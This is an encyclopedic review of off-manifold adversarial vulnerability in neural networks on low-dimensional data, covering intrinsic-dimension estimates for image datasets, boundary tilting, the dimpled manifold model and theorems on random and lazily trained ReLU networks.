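# Off-manifold adversarial vulnerability of neural networks on low-dimensional data

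## Low-dimensional data and perturbations that leave it

Off-manifold adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of a trained neural network to change its answer when an input moves a short distance away from the region where the data lie. Photographs, scanned digits and many other kinds of data fill only a thin part of the space of possible inputs, since most arrangements of pixels look like static. A network learns from examples inside that part but computes an answer for every possible input, and the answer can switch from right to wrong just outside the data.

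The effect is one form of a more general weakness to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that an attacker makes to an input so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with observing this weakness in 2013 and note that people often cannot see the change. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, give an example from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in which a network classifies a 5 as a 3 after minor changes to the background pixels, while a person still reads a 5.

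Whether a perturbation is small depends on the norm used to measure it and on the size of the input. An input with D coordinates is a point in a space of D dimensions, called the ambient dimension. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so D = 784; an image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has D = 3,072. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The ℓ2 norm can be up to √D times the ℓ∞ norm. For example, a change of 0.01 to every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 but an ℓ2 norm of about 0.55. If each coordinate of the image is about 1 in size, the image has an ℓ2 norm of about √D, or 55, so a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1 is small relative to it.

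### The networks and their training

Most of the theory concerns the two-layer ReLU network, which is about the simplest network that still behaves like one. Its output at an input x is

N(x) = u₁·max(0, w₁·x) + … + uₘ·max(0, wₘ·x).

Each of the m units takes the dot product of its weight vector wᵢ with the input x, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by its output weight uᵢ. The network's output N(x) is the sum of these terms, and m is its width. A neuron is active at x if wᵢ·x is positive, and the other neurons contribute nothing there. The predicted class, +1 or −1, is the sign of N(x), and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where N(x) = 0.

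Before training, the weights are random numbers. Melamed and colleagues use a common recipe: every coordinate of wᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/D, which gives each weight vector a length of about 1, and every uᵢ is 1/√m or −1/√m with equal chance. Gradient descent then repeatedly shifts the weights a small step in the direction that lowers a loss fastest. The logistic loss adds up log(1 + e^(−y·N(x))) over the training examples, where y is the correct class. An example with score 0 pulls on the output with strength 1/2, and one with a correct score of size 5 with strength below 0.007. Training therefore slows sharply once every example has a comfortable score, but it never quite stops. If it runs indefinitely the weights grow without limit, and under some regularity conditions their direction approaches a stationary point of the max-margin problem, which asks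 for the smallest-norm weights that give every training point a correct output of at least 1 in size. (A stationary point satisfies the problem's first-order conditions and need not be its best solution.)

The input gradient, the derivative of N with respect to x, gives a first estimate of how easily a small change in x can move the output. For a two-layer ReLU network, it is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active neurons. As long as a perturbation z switches no neuron on or off, the output changes by exactly the inner product of the gradient and z, so the nearest sign change lies at an ℓ2 distance of |N(x)| divided by the gradient's length. Over longer distances neurons do switch, so a large gradient suggests vulnerability but does not prove it, as Melamed and colleagues point out. They prove separately that an adversarial perturbation exists.

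### Lazy training

Some of the theory depends on how far the weights move during training. In lazy training, every weight stays so close to its random starting value that the network behaves as if it were linear in its weights. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, define it by comparing two training runs from the same starting weights, one of the network and one of its linear approximation around those weights. The two runs are always close at first, and training is lazy if they stay close until it ends.

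Very wide networks tend to train this way because the change in output is spread over many neurons. Suppose that the output at x has to change by 1, and that each active neuron shifts its weight vector by a length δ along x, in whichever direction helps. Each then contributes δ‖x‖/√m. With about half of the m neurons active, the total is δ‖x‖√m/2, so a shift of δ = 2/(‖x‖√m) is enough. For an input of length 55 and a width of 10,000, that is about 0.0004, while each weight vector starts with a length of about 1. Shifts of this size switch few neurons on or off, and while none switches, the output is exactly linear in the first-layer weights.

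Whether a wide network trains lazily also depends on how its units' contributions are scaled. Chizat and colleagues bound a measure of departure from laziness by a quantity of order 1/√m + 1/(m·α), where α is the factor that multiplies each unit's contribution. With α = 1/√m, both terms vanish as the network widens. With α = 1/m, the second term stays at 1, and the network can still change substantially at any width. Their proof assumes smooth units, which ReLUs are not, but they also produce lazy training in a ReLU network by starting from larger random weights. The lecture notes *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) likewise treat laziness as a by-product of how the network is parametrised. When Chizat and colleagues pushed convolutional networks, a standard type for images, into the lazy regime, the networks performed worse, so a theorem about lazy networks may not describe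 the classifiers that people use.

### Moving along the data and away from it

In the simplest model of low-dimensional data, every example lies in a linear subspace of dimension d, called the data subspace. The dimension gap, g = D − d, is the number of independent directions orthogonal to this subspace, where D is the dimension of the input space. Any perturbation z is the sum of an on-manifold part, which lies inside the subspace, and an off-manifold part, which is orthogonal to it. The squared ℓ2 lengths of the two parts add up to that of z. The ℓ∞ norm has no such identity, since both parts can change the same pixels.

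Let D = 2 and d = 1, with all data on the horizontal axis, class +1 to the right of zero and class −1 to the left. The scores N = x₁ and N = x₁ + 10x₂ both classify every example correctly, and they are equal on all the data because x₂ is 0 there. For the same reason, gradient descent without weight decay leaves the coefficient of x₂ at its initial value. At the point (1, 0), changing the predicted class by moving along the axis takes a step of more than 1, which ends on the other class's side. Under the second score, a downward step of just over 0.1 also changes the prediction.

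Haldar and colleagues draw a similar picture, in which the data lie on line segments in a plane. They compare the boundary the network learns with that of an "oracle", a human who can label any input. The two boundaries roughly agree along the segments, because the data constrain the network there. An on-manifold perturbation that crosses one therefore tends to cross the other, and a person might also hesitate over the result. Off the segments, the learned boundary is an extrapolation, and a perturbation can cross it without coming near the human one.

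Off-manifold errors are the more troubling kind because the perturbation does not make the input more like the other class. If z is nonzero and orthogonal to the data subspace, the squared distance from x + z to any data point x′ is ‖x − x′‖² + ‖z‖², so adding z moves the input away from every data point, whatever its class. In the example above, the vertical step increases the input's distance to the point (−1, 0) from 2 to about 2.0025, yet the network now puts the input in that point's class.

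The argument needs some care when the data lie on a curved manifold. A manifold is a set that looks flat up close, as a circle or the surface of a sphere does. Off-manifold then means orthogonal to the tangent space, the flat approximation to the manifold at the input. A step from a point on a circle towards the centre is off-manifold in this sense, but it brings the input closer to the far side of the circle. If the step is short compared with the distance between classes, it brings the input only slightly closer, and the argument still holds.

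### How many dimensions image data have

The manifold hypothesis holds that real data lie on or near a low-dimensional set. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, call it controversial for natural images. They repeat two qualitative arguments that Goodfellow and colleagues gave in its favour: adjusting an image's brightness or contrast produces close neighbours, and random pixels hardly ever form a meaningful picture.

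Principal component analysis finds orthogonal directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them. Melamed and colleagues applied it to whole datasets and needed 216 of 3,072 directions to capture 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10, and 153 of 784 for MNIST.

Local estimates of intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which one can move from a given image without leaving the data, are far lower. The usual method uses the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional set, the number of points within a radius r grows like r^d, so these distances give an estimate of d. Pope and colleagues tested such an estimator on artificial images from a generator with only 10 free inputs, and the estimates settled around 10. Haldar and colleagues compared three local methods and got values from 9 to 38 for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The methods disagree on which dataset has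 the higher dimension. Local principal component analysis gives 38 for MNIST and 9 for CIFAR-10, while both neighbour-based methods put CIFAR-10 higher.

The neighbour-based figures are probably too low. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, used a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. Near the manifold, its corrections point almost straight back to the data, so corrections from many noisy copies of an image span the directions orthogonal to the manifold, and counting these directions gives g. On two sets of synthetic images with a known dimension of 100, this method returned 100 and 98, while the neighbour method returned between 34 and 40. On MNIST, the diffusion method gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. Two later works also used diffusion models and got similar estimates: *Hardness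 of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), and Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*. These estimators also have faults. Kamkari and colleagues found that the method of Stanczuk and colleagues, in its original setting, returned almost the full ambient dimension on their synthetic data.

Newer work has not settled the intrinsic dimension of image data. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) combined the distances and angles between neighbouring data points to estimate a dimension of 25 for the koala class of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. After they evened out the contrast of the images, the same estimator gave 72.

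| Measure | Source | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components, 90% of variance | Melamed and colleagues | 86 | 98 | – |
| Principal components, 95% of variance | Melamed and colleagues | 153 | 216 | – |
| Nearest neighbours | Pope and colleagues | 7–13 | 13–26 | 26–43 |
| Three local methods | Haldar and colleagues | 13–38 | 9–32 | – |
| Distances and angles, single classes | Huang and colleagues | 14–20 | 16–34 | 21–59 |
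| Diffusion model, by digit | Stanczuk and colleagues | 66–152 | – | – |
| Diffusion model, by digit | *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* | 66–120 | – | – |
| Diffusion model, average | Kamkari and colleagues | about 130 | – | – |

Part of the spread is error, but principal components and local estimates also measure different things. Principal component analysis counts the directions of a flat subspace that holds most of the data, and a curved set of low dimension can extend in many directions. Stanczuk and colleagues give an extreme example, the curve (sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t), which has dimension 1 but for which a version of principal component analysis counts 98. A milder example is an object sliding across a photograph, which has one degree of freedom but changes hundreds of pixels. Local estimates can also depend on scale. Kamkari and colleagues note that estimates of their kind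 ignore any direction along which the data vary less than the chosen noise level, so a thin ring-shaped tube counts as a surface at a low noise level and as a circle at a high one.

This disagreement has a limited effect on the theory of off-manifold perturbations, because the results depend more on g than on d. Whether MNIST has 7 dimensions or 153, between 80% and 99% of all directions are orthogonal to the data. The share is much smaller for some datasets. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* reports an estimated dimension of 596 out of 784 for one class of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing.

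A more serious difficulty is that real images vary slightly in nearly every direction. In CIFAR-10, the 216 leading components leave 5% of the variance to the other 2,856, each of which carries on average about 1/250 as much as a leading component. For MNIST, Stanczuk and colleagues report that the version of principal component analysis that miscounted the curve gives 706 dimensions out of 784. They reasonably treat this as an overestimate of the manifold's dimension, though it hints at how widely small variations spread. An exact data subspace is therefore an idealisation. With real images, a direction counts as off-manifold because the variance along it is low, and since that variance is not zero, training still has some effect on the weights in that direction.

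Researchers have variously attributed networks' fragility off the manifold to decision boundaries that run close to the data, the near-random weights of wide networks, weight components that training never changes, small offsets between groups of data that fully trained networks rely on, and slow learning where the data vary little. These accounts differ on how small the perturbation is compared with the input and how it shrinks as g grows. They also differ on whether longer training removes the weakness. Haldar and colleagues hold that the kind Melamed and colleagues describe disappears at convergence, but that another cause remains. The other disagreements are over whether theorems about flat subspaces and two-layer networks extend to curved data and deep networks, and whether attacks on real classifiers leave the data manifold at all.

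## The geometric account: decision boundaries that run close to the data

The earliest of these accounts does not depend on a theory of training. The data barely constrain the decision boundary outside the manifold, so the boundary may happen to run close alongside the data, and a short step off the manifold then crosses it.

### Tilting a flat boundary

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) try to explain how a network can separate two classes well when almost every image lies a tiny distance from an input that the network puts in the other class. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed this to linearity, because tiny changes to many coordinates can add up to a large change in the score. Tanay and Griffin object that the score itself also grows with the number of coordinates, so the perturbation's effect does not grow relative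 to the score. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximizes the gap between two classes. The ℓ2 norm of the perturbation that flipped the classification of 99% of the test digits grew from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the norm of the images, and the perturbation looked about as strong as before.

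Their own explanation is that the boundary tilts towards the data. Suppose all the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, and the boundary is a line through the origin with unit normal (cos θ, sin θ). The score of a data point (a, 0) is then a·cos θ, which has the same sign as a for every θ below 90°, so tilting the line changes no prediction on the data. But the distance from (a, 0) to the line is |a|·cos θ. For a = 1, it is 1 when the line is vertical, 0.71 at a tilt of 45°, 0.1 at 84° and 0.02 at 89°. The score x₁ + 10x₂ from the earlier example corresponds to a tilt of about 84°.

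If the data also vary a little in the vertical direction, tilting the boundary reduces accuracy, though perhaps very little. Tanay and Griffin analyze normally distributed data with a horizontal variance of 1 and a vertical variance of one millionth. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the prediction for only 0.2% of the points but brings it about six times closer to a point on the axis.

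To see whether real classifiers tilt, they trained the support vector machine on the 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The angle between its weight vector and the line joining the two class means was 4° under the strongest penalty and 83° under the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. With weaker penalties, the classifier fitted peculiarities of the training digits by relying on directions in which digits vary little. Rescaling the data can make this reliance far worse. After they rescaled all principal components to equal variance, a common preprocessing step, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of around 10⁻¹⁸ changed a digit's class, although the classifier got only 1.5% of the test digits wrong.

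The weight vector never tilted along directions in which the digits do not vary, because such directions cannot help to fit the training set. Overfitting can therefore explain tilting along directions of low variance, but not tilting away from an exact data subspace. Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks overfit in a nonlinear version of the same way, but did not test this. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed examples, removes the tilt in deep networks. In its experiments, training against a stronger attack left adversarial examples closer to their projections onto the image manifold, which is consistent with the conjecture.

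### How many examples cover a neighbourhood of the data

Tilting concerns a single flat boundary. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) ask how much data is needed to determine a boundary of any shape. Their attacker may move any point on the data manifold by up to ε, so a robust classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. This tube has the full D dimensions of the input space, although the manifold itself has only d.

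They compare the tube with what adversarial training covers. Their idealised version of such training guarantees correct answers within a ball around every training example and nothing elsewhere. Let n be the number of examples, V the d-dimensional volume of the manifold, and v(k) the volume of a ball of radius 1 in k dimensions. The balls of radius ε fill a volume of at most n·v(D)·ε^D. The tube fills at least V·v(g)·ε^g, because each point of the manifold carries its own g-dimensional ball of orthogonal directions. Dividing one by the other gives

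share of the tube covered ≤ (n·ε^d / V) · v(D)/v(g) ≈ (n·ε^d / V) · (2π/g)^(d/2),

where the approximation holds for large g. With the number of examples fixed, the share falls to zero as the dimension gap grows.

By the same comparison, covering the tube of radius 1 around a flat d-dimensional cube of side s with balls of radius 1 centered on training examples takes at least about (g/2π)^(d/2)·s^d examples. For a square of side 20, the exact bound is about 760 at g = 10, 6,500 at g = 100 and 32,000 at g = 500, while 225 balls are enough to cover the square itself, whatever g is. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that balls around the training examples are a poor model of the tube, and that adversarial examples can remain after adversarial training with a realistic amount of data.

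This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because in high dimensions nearly all of a tube's volume lies close to its outer surface. At g = 100, less than 0.01% of the volume of a tube of radius ε around a flat manifold lies within 0.9ε of the manifold. An attacker looks for the nearest error, regardless of where most of the volume lies. If every point of a flat manifold lies within δ of some training example, balls of radius 1 around the examples contain everything within √(1 − δ²) of the manifold, a distance that does not depend on g. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this calculation elsewhere in the paper. The number of examples needed for robustness at distances somewhat below the balls' radius therefore depends on d and does not increase with the dimension gap.

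Vulnerability also depends on the classifier. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, handles off-manifold perturbations well because a step orthogonal to a flat manifold does not change which of that manifold's examples is closest. For two parallel flat sheets, one per class, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that idealised adversarial training needs at least 2^(d/2) times as many examples as a nearest-neighbour classifier to reach the same robustness.

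Their 2018 experiments used two artificial datasets in which they could vary g. One consists of two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, with 1,000 random training points on each. Averaged over 20 retrainings of an ordinary network, robust accuracy fell steadily as g rose, while a nearest-neighbour classifier correctly classified almost all of the same perturbed inputs. The other consists of two parallel squares of side 20, a distance of 2 apart, with 450 training points on a regular grid and test points at the centres of the grid cells. They trained networks on this dataset against perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1. Attacks with smaller norms still succeeded, and the norm needed to succeed shrank as g grew.

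With 450 training points, the test points lie about 1 away from the nearest training examples. Balls of radius 1 around those examples barely reach the test points, so even ideal adversarial training would guarantee nothing just above or below them at any g. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also tried 1,682 and 6,498 training points, for which ideal adversarial training would be correct up to 0.87 and 0.97 from the squares. The balls leave no gaps within those distances, so any dependence on g that remains there must come from networks that fall short of the ideal. The extra points helped, most of all when g was small, but the networks never became as robust as the nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points.

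At the time, researchers disagreed about whether adversarial examples lie off the manifold at all. Gilmer and colleagues had trained networks on two concentric spheres of dimension 499 in a 500-dimensional space, where g is only 1, and found errors on the spheres themselves. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) concluded that no study had provided sufficient evidence for the off-manifold view. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell sampled their circles densely so that the network would classify the data correctly. They then measured the angle between one-step gradient attacks and the normal space, the set of directions orthogonal to the circle at the input. Most of the attacks were within 10° of the normal space. The table compares their figures with the share of random directions that would fall within the same angle, which depends only on D and d.

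| Dimension gap g | Attacks within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The attacks align with the normal space better than chance only when g is small, and there the measure has another weakness. At g = 1, the input space is just the plane containing the circles. The normal space is then the line through the centre, which is also the direct route to the other circle, so even a sensible boundary between the circles would produce attacks along it. The angles therefore do not establish that the networks were especially fragile outside the plane. The decline in robust accuracy as g increases is better evidence.

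Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked an adversarially trained network on MNIST with perturbations of ℓ∞ norm 0.5. These reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, but nearest neighbours kept 78% accuracy on the same perturbed digits. Attacks built against nearest neighbours did fool it, but the altered digits began to look like digits of the other class, so these errors are closer to on-manifold errors. A follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), builds the robustness of nearest neighbours into adversarial training. It limits perturbations to Voronoi cells, the regions of inputs closest to a given training example, instead of balls. It reports state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST but only competitive results on CIFAR-10.

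### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes a shape for the boundary. In this model, the image manifold is like a flat sheet halfway up a cube. The boundary between two classes is a second sheet lying almost against the first, rather than a wall that cuts it from top to bottom. The second sheet bends in shallow dimples to pass just below the training examples of one class and just above those of the other. Any image is therefore a short vertical step from the boundary, while the nearest image of the other class is far off to the side.

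Training reaches this shape in two phases. The boundary starts out randomly oriented, and every misclassified example pulls it towards the manifold, which Shamir and colleagues compare to hammering a thin metal sheet into place. Once the boundary lies close to the manifold, further training only makes dimples in it. If the network's output changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the manifold, shallow dimples can give confident answers, and the boundary need not bend sharply between neighbouring examples of different classes. This steepness also means that adversarial examples lie close to the data. If adversarial training moves each example a distance 2ε towards and past the boundary, the dimples have to become about 2ε deeper, which would explain why such training is harder and often lowers accuracy.

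The dimpled manifold model also offers an explanation for an experiment that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019. They perturbed training images so that a network misclassified them, relabelled the images with the wrong classes, and trained a new network on these alone. The new network still classified many unaltered test images correctly. According to the model, a cat image that the first network classifies as a deer after perturbation has moved from above the decision boundary to below it, and a bird image that it classifies as a cat has moved from below to above. A new boundary that separates the perturbed images by their new labels is therefore almost in the same place as the old one.

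Shamir and colleagues tested for the two phases by training a network to separate the even-numbered classes of CIFAR-10 from the odd-numbered ones. After each pass through the data, they estimated the average distance from 100 random training images to the boundary. This average fell during the first passes and then stayed roughly level. That fits the model, but an average distance cannot show whether the boundary runs parallel to the manifold or crosses it in many places.

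Their main experiments compare perturbations along the manifold with perturbations away from it. Nobody knows the true manifold of images, so they approximated it with an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Slightly changing one number in the code moves the rebuilt image in one direction along the manifold, and the directions for all the numbers together span a local tangent space. They ran a standard attack that follows the input gradient in small steps, and projected each step onto either the tangent space or the directions orthogonal to it. The autoencoder covered only planes and cars for CIFAR-10, and only goldfish and white sharks for ImageNet.

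| Quantity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient dimension D | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Length of the autoencoder's code | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Mean ℓ2 norm, unconstrained attack | about 1.0 | about 0.30 | about 0.15 |
| Mean ℓ2 norm, off-manifold attack | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Mean ℓ2 norm, on-manifold attack | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |
| Norm of an unconstrained perturbation divided by that of its on-manifold part | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
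| The same ratio for a random direction | 7 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

(The norms for the unconstrained attack follow from the percentages Shamir and colleagues give for the other two.) Confining the attack to off-manifold directions made the perturbations at most 3% longer, while confining it to the manifold made them about four to six times longer. The on-manifold perturbations to the small images were also easier to interpret. To turn a 7 into a 9, for example, the attack drew a loop at the top.

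These results show that short off-manifold perturbations are enough to fool the networks, but not that training made the networks especially sensitive off the manifold. A random direction is also almost perpendicular to a low-dimensional manifold, and on MNIST and ImageNet it would be closer to perpendicular than the attacks were. The attacks favoured off-manifold directions more than chance would only on CIFAR-10, and then only slightly. Shamir and colleagues report this baseline and suggest that MNIST falls short of it because a linear classifier already does well on that dataset.

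The lengths of the on-manifold perturbations add little independent evidence. If the score is close to linear around an image, an on-manifold attack has to be longer than an unconstrained one by the ratio in the second-to-last row of the table, and the measured factors of 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7 are close to that ratio. A network whose input gradient pointed in a random direction would give factors of 7, 4.9 and 6.5. A similar gap would therefore appear if the network were equally sensitive in every direction and there were many more directions off the manifold than along it.

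The approximated manifold is also coarse. The average ℓ2 distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, while the adversarial perturbations had sizes of about 1.0, 0.30 and 0.15. The tangent space is therefore taken at a reconstruction that is much farther from the original image than the adversarial example is.

Artificial data avoid this problem, and the model does better on them in one respect. Shamir and colleagues generated points in 3,072 dimensions from 128 random numbers and split them into two classes. When the map from numbers to points was curved, the first step of an attack was much longer than its on-manifold part, by a factor of 33 for a map built from trigonometric functions and 18 for one built from polynomials. The factor for a random direction is 4.9, so the networks did favour off-manifold directions. When the map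 was linear, the data lay in a flat subspace, and the factor was 1.0001, meaning the attack stayed almost entirely within that subspace. Shamir and colleagues had expected this, since going off the manifold brings no advantage when a flat boundary can already separate the classes.

Melamed and colleagues have since proved that off-manifold adversarial perturbations exist for two-layer networks on flat data. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight, may explain why this result differs from that of Shamir and colleagues for small two-layer networks, whose listed settings include it. It would shrink toward zero any weights that the data do not constrain.

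### What geometry leaves to training

The arguments of Tanay and Griffin and of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that a decision boundary can lie close to the data, but not that gradient descent produces one. Tanay and Griffin prove that if the data have a flat direction, there is always a tilted boundary that is as accurate as an untilted one. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's idealised learner may answer wrongly outside its balls, but it does not have to, and a nearest-neighbour classifier mostly does not.

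Shamir and colleagues describe how training might produce it, but their hammered-sheet analogy fails when the data lie exactly in a subspace. In their drawing, the image sheet floats at height 0.5, so every input has a nonzero vertical coordinate and training can change the vertical weights. If the sheet passes through the origin, training leaves those weights at their initial values, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. The slope of the network's output in the vertical direction then depends on its random initial weights and on which neurons are active, so the shape of the data alone cannot determine how steep it is.

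## The lazy-training account: wide networks keep the fragility of random ones

In the lazy-training account, a network's output is steep off the manifold because of its random starting weights. A wide network with random weights already has a large input gradient at almost any input, and training that barely changes the weights preserves most of that gradient. The argument does not depend on the shape of the data.

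### Why a random network is fragile

The argument is easiest to follow for inputs of length 1, so we divide every input by √D and multiply every starting weight vector wᵢ by √D. Each coordinate of wᵢ then has variance 1, and wᵢ has length about √D. The rescaling doesn't change any product wᵢ·x or the size of a perturbation relative to its input. The output weights uᵢ are still 1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability.

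For any fixed x of length 1, each wᵢ·x is then normal with mean 0 and variance 1. About half the neurons are active, and their contributions mostly cancel because their output weights have random signs. In a wide network, N(x) is close to normal with mean 0 and variance 1/2, so its size is typically about 0.7, regardless of D.

The input gradient, the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active neurons, is much longer. Whether a neuron is active depends only on the component of wᵢ along x, so the components orthogonal to x are still random. Summing about m/2 of them, each multiplied by ±1/√m, gives a random vector with variance 1/2 in each of D − 1 directions. Its length is about √(D/2), or 20 for MNIST.

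If the network were exactly linear around x, the nearest sign change would lie at a distance of

|N(x)| / ‖∇N(x)‖ ≈ |ξ| / √D,

where ξ is a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. For a given input, half of all random networks would have a sign change within 0.67/√D, and 95% within 2/√D. At D = 784 these distances are 2.4% and 7% of the input's length.

A ReLU network is not exactly linear, because the step also switches some neurons on or off. A step of length r in a fixed direction orthogonal to x switches a fraction of roughly r/π of the neurons. For r = 1/√D at D = 784, that is 1.1% of them, which changes the gradient by about 15% of its length. Both percentages shrink as D grows, so a single gradient step somewhat longer than the linear estimate usually flips the sign of the output. A rigorous proof is harder because the attack follows the gradient, which depends on the same random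 weights that determine which neurons switch.

### Results for random networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that when every layer is much narrower than the one before, following the gradient from any fixed input x for a distance of about ‖x‖/√D, up to a logarithmic factor, flips the sign of the output for most choices of random weights. Their proof does not need the network to be nearly linear. When a layer is much narrower than the previous one, small changes in the previous layer's active neurons can produce any small change in the narrower layer's inputs. The gradient therefore cannot become small anywhere near x, so an attacker who keeps following it eventually pushes the output past zero.

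Daniely and Schacham's result differs from older theorems in which the data alone make every classifier fragile. For example, if the inputs fill a high-dimensional sphere evenly, any classifier that assigns a sizeable part of the sphere to each class has a boundary close to most inputs. Daniely and Schacham argue that cases where a robust classifier exists are more interesting, because people evidently recognise images without this weakness. Their theorem covers such cases because it holds for any distribution of inputs.

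They also trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, after scaling the images to a length of 28. When they attacked 1,000 images, they found an adversarial perturbation a few units long for most of them, roughly the size that the theory gives for random weights. The theorem does not apply to these networks, which had 100 neurons in every hidden layer and whose weights were no longer random.

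Later work relaxed the limits on width and depth. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) showed that a random two-layer network wider than the input dimension is almost linear over distances much shorter than the input, so one gradient step is enough to fool it. For ReLUs, their proof needs a width between about D·log²D and exp(D^0.24). They also point out that a step along the sum of uᵢwᵢ over all neurons, active or not, would work. That direction does not depend on x, so one perturbation could fool the network on most inputs of a given predicted class. By the estimates above, this perturbation would need to be only about 1.4 times as long as a gradient step.

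Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths. The constants in their bound get worse with depth. The paper also shows that some limit on depth is necessary, because a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a power of D can compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

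*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the remaining upper limit on width. Montanari and Wu found the limit puzzling because it seemed to leave open the possibility that exponentially wide networks are more robust than merely very wide ones, although the two generalise about equally well. To remove it, they required the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, rather than in every direction around x. Their result also covers most activation functions. They add that the deep, almost constant network is a special case because it gives every input the same sign. A random network that assigns both signs to a fair share of the sphere must have adversarial examples, though a single gradient step may not find them if the network is very deep.

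| Result | Layers | Width | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | any fixed number | each layer much narrower than the last | many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two | D·log²D to exp(D^0.24), for ReLUs | one gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | any fixed number | narrowest layer above a power of log(widest layer) | one gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | any fixed number | large, with no upper limit | one gradient step |

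*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proves that, for random networks of almost any architecture, the nearest decision boundary is usually at least about 1/√D of the input's norm away, up to logarithmic factors. The same fraction applies in the ℓ2 norm, the ℓ∞ norm and any other ℓp norm. The smallest perturbation that changes a random network's output class is therefore typically on the order of 1/√D of the input's norm.

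### From random to lazily trained networks

Classifiers used in practice are trained, and Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear to have the same problem as random ones. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, answer this for two-layer ReLU networks that train lazily. They fix the output weights and consider the lazy ball, which is the set of all networks whose first-layer weight vectors each lie within C/√m of their starting values, where m is the width and C is a constant. For input dimension D = 784, m = 100,000 and C = 10, a weight vector that starts with a length of about 28 may move by at most about 0.03.

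Shifts of this size are still large enough for learning. By the earlier lazy-training estimate, changing the output at a unit-length input by 1 takes a shift of about 2/√m in every active neuron, which corresponds to C = 2.

The theorem holds for any fixed input x of length 1. With probability at least 1 − γ over the starting weights, one gradient step with a length of order 1/√D flips the sign of N(x) for every network in the lazy ball at once, provided that

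max(D^2.4, C₃·log(1/γ)) ≤ m ≤ C₄·exp(D^0.24),

where C₃ and C₄ do not depend on m or D. Because the statement covers the whole ball, it does not matter how training picks a network from it. The training set may include x itself, and the training may be adversarial.

Wang and colleagues prove three lemmas, which extend the estimates for random networks to the whole ball.

The output starts at order 1 and stays small. Moving a neuron's weight vector by C/√m changes its activation by at most C/√m, and the output weight reduces this to at most C/m. Summed over m neurons, the change is at most C. This step determines the radius of the ball, because if weights could move by more than order 1/√m, the output could grow without bound as the network widens.

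The gradient's length stays at least √D/4. The shifts directly change the gradient by at most C. They can also switch neurons on or off, but only those whose wᵢ·x started within C/√m of zero. With m = 100,000 and C = 10, that is about 2.5% of the neurons, and the percentage falls as the network widens.

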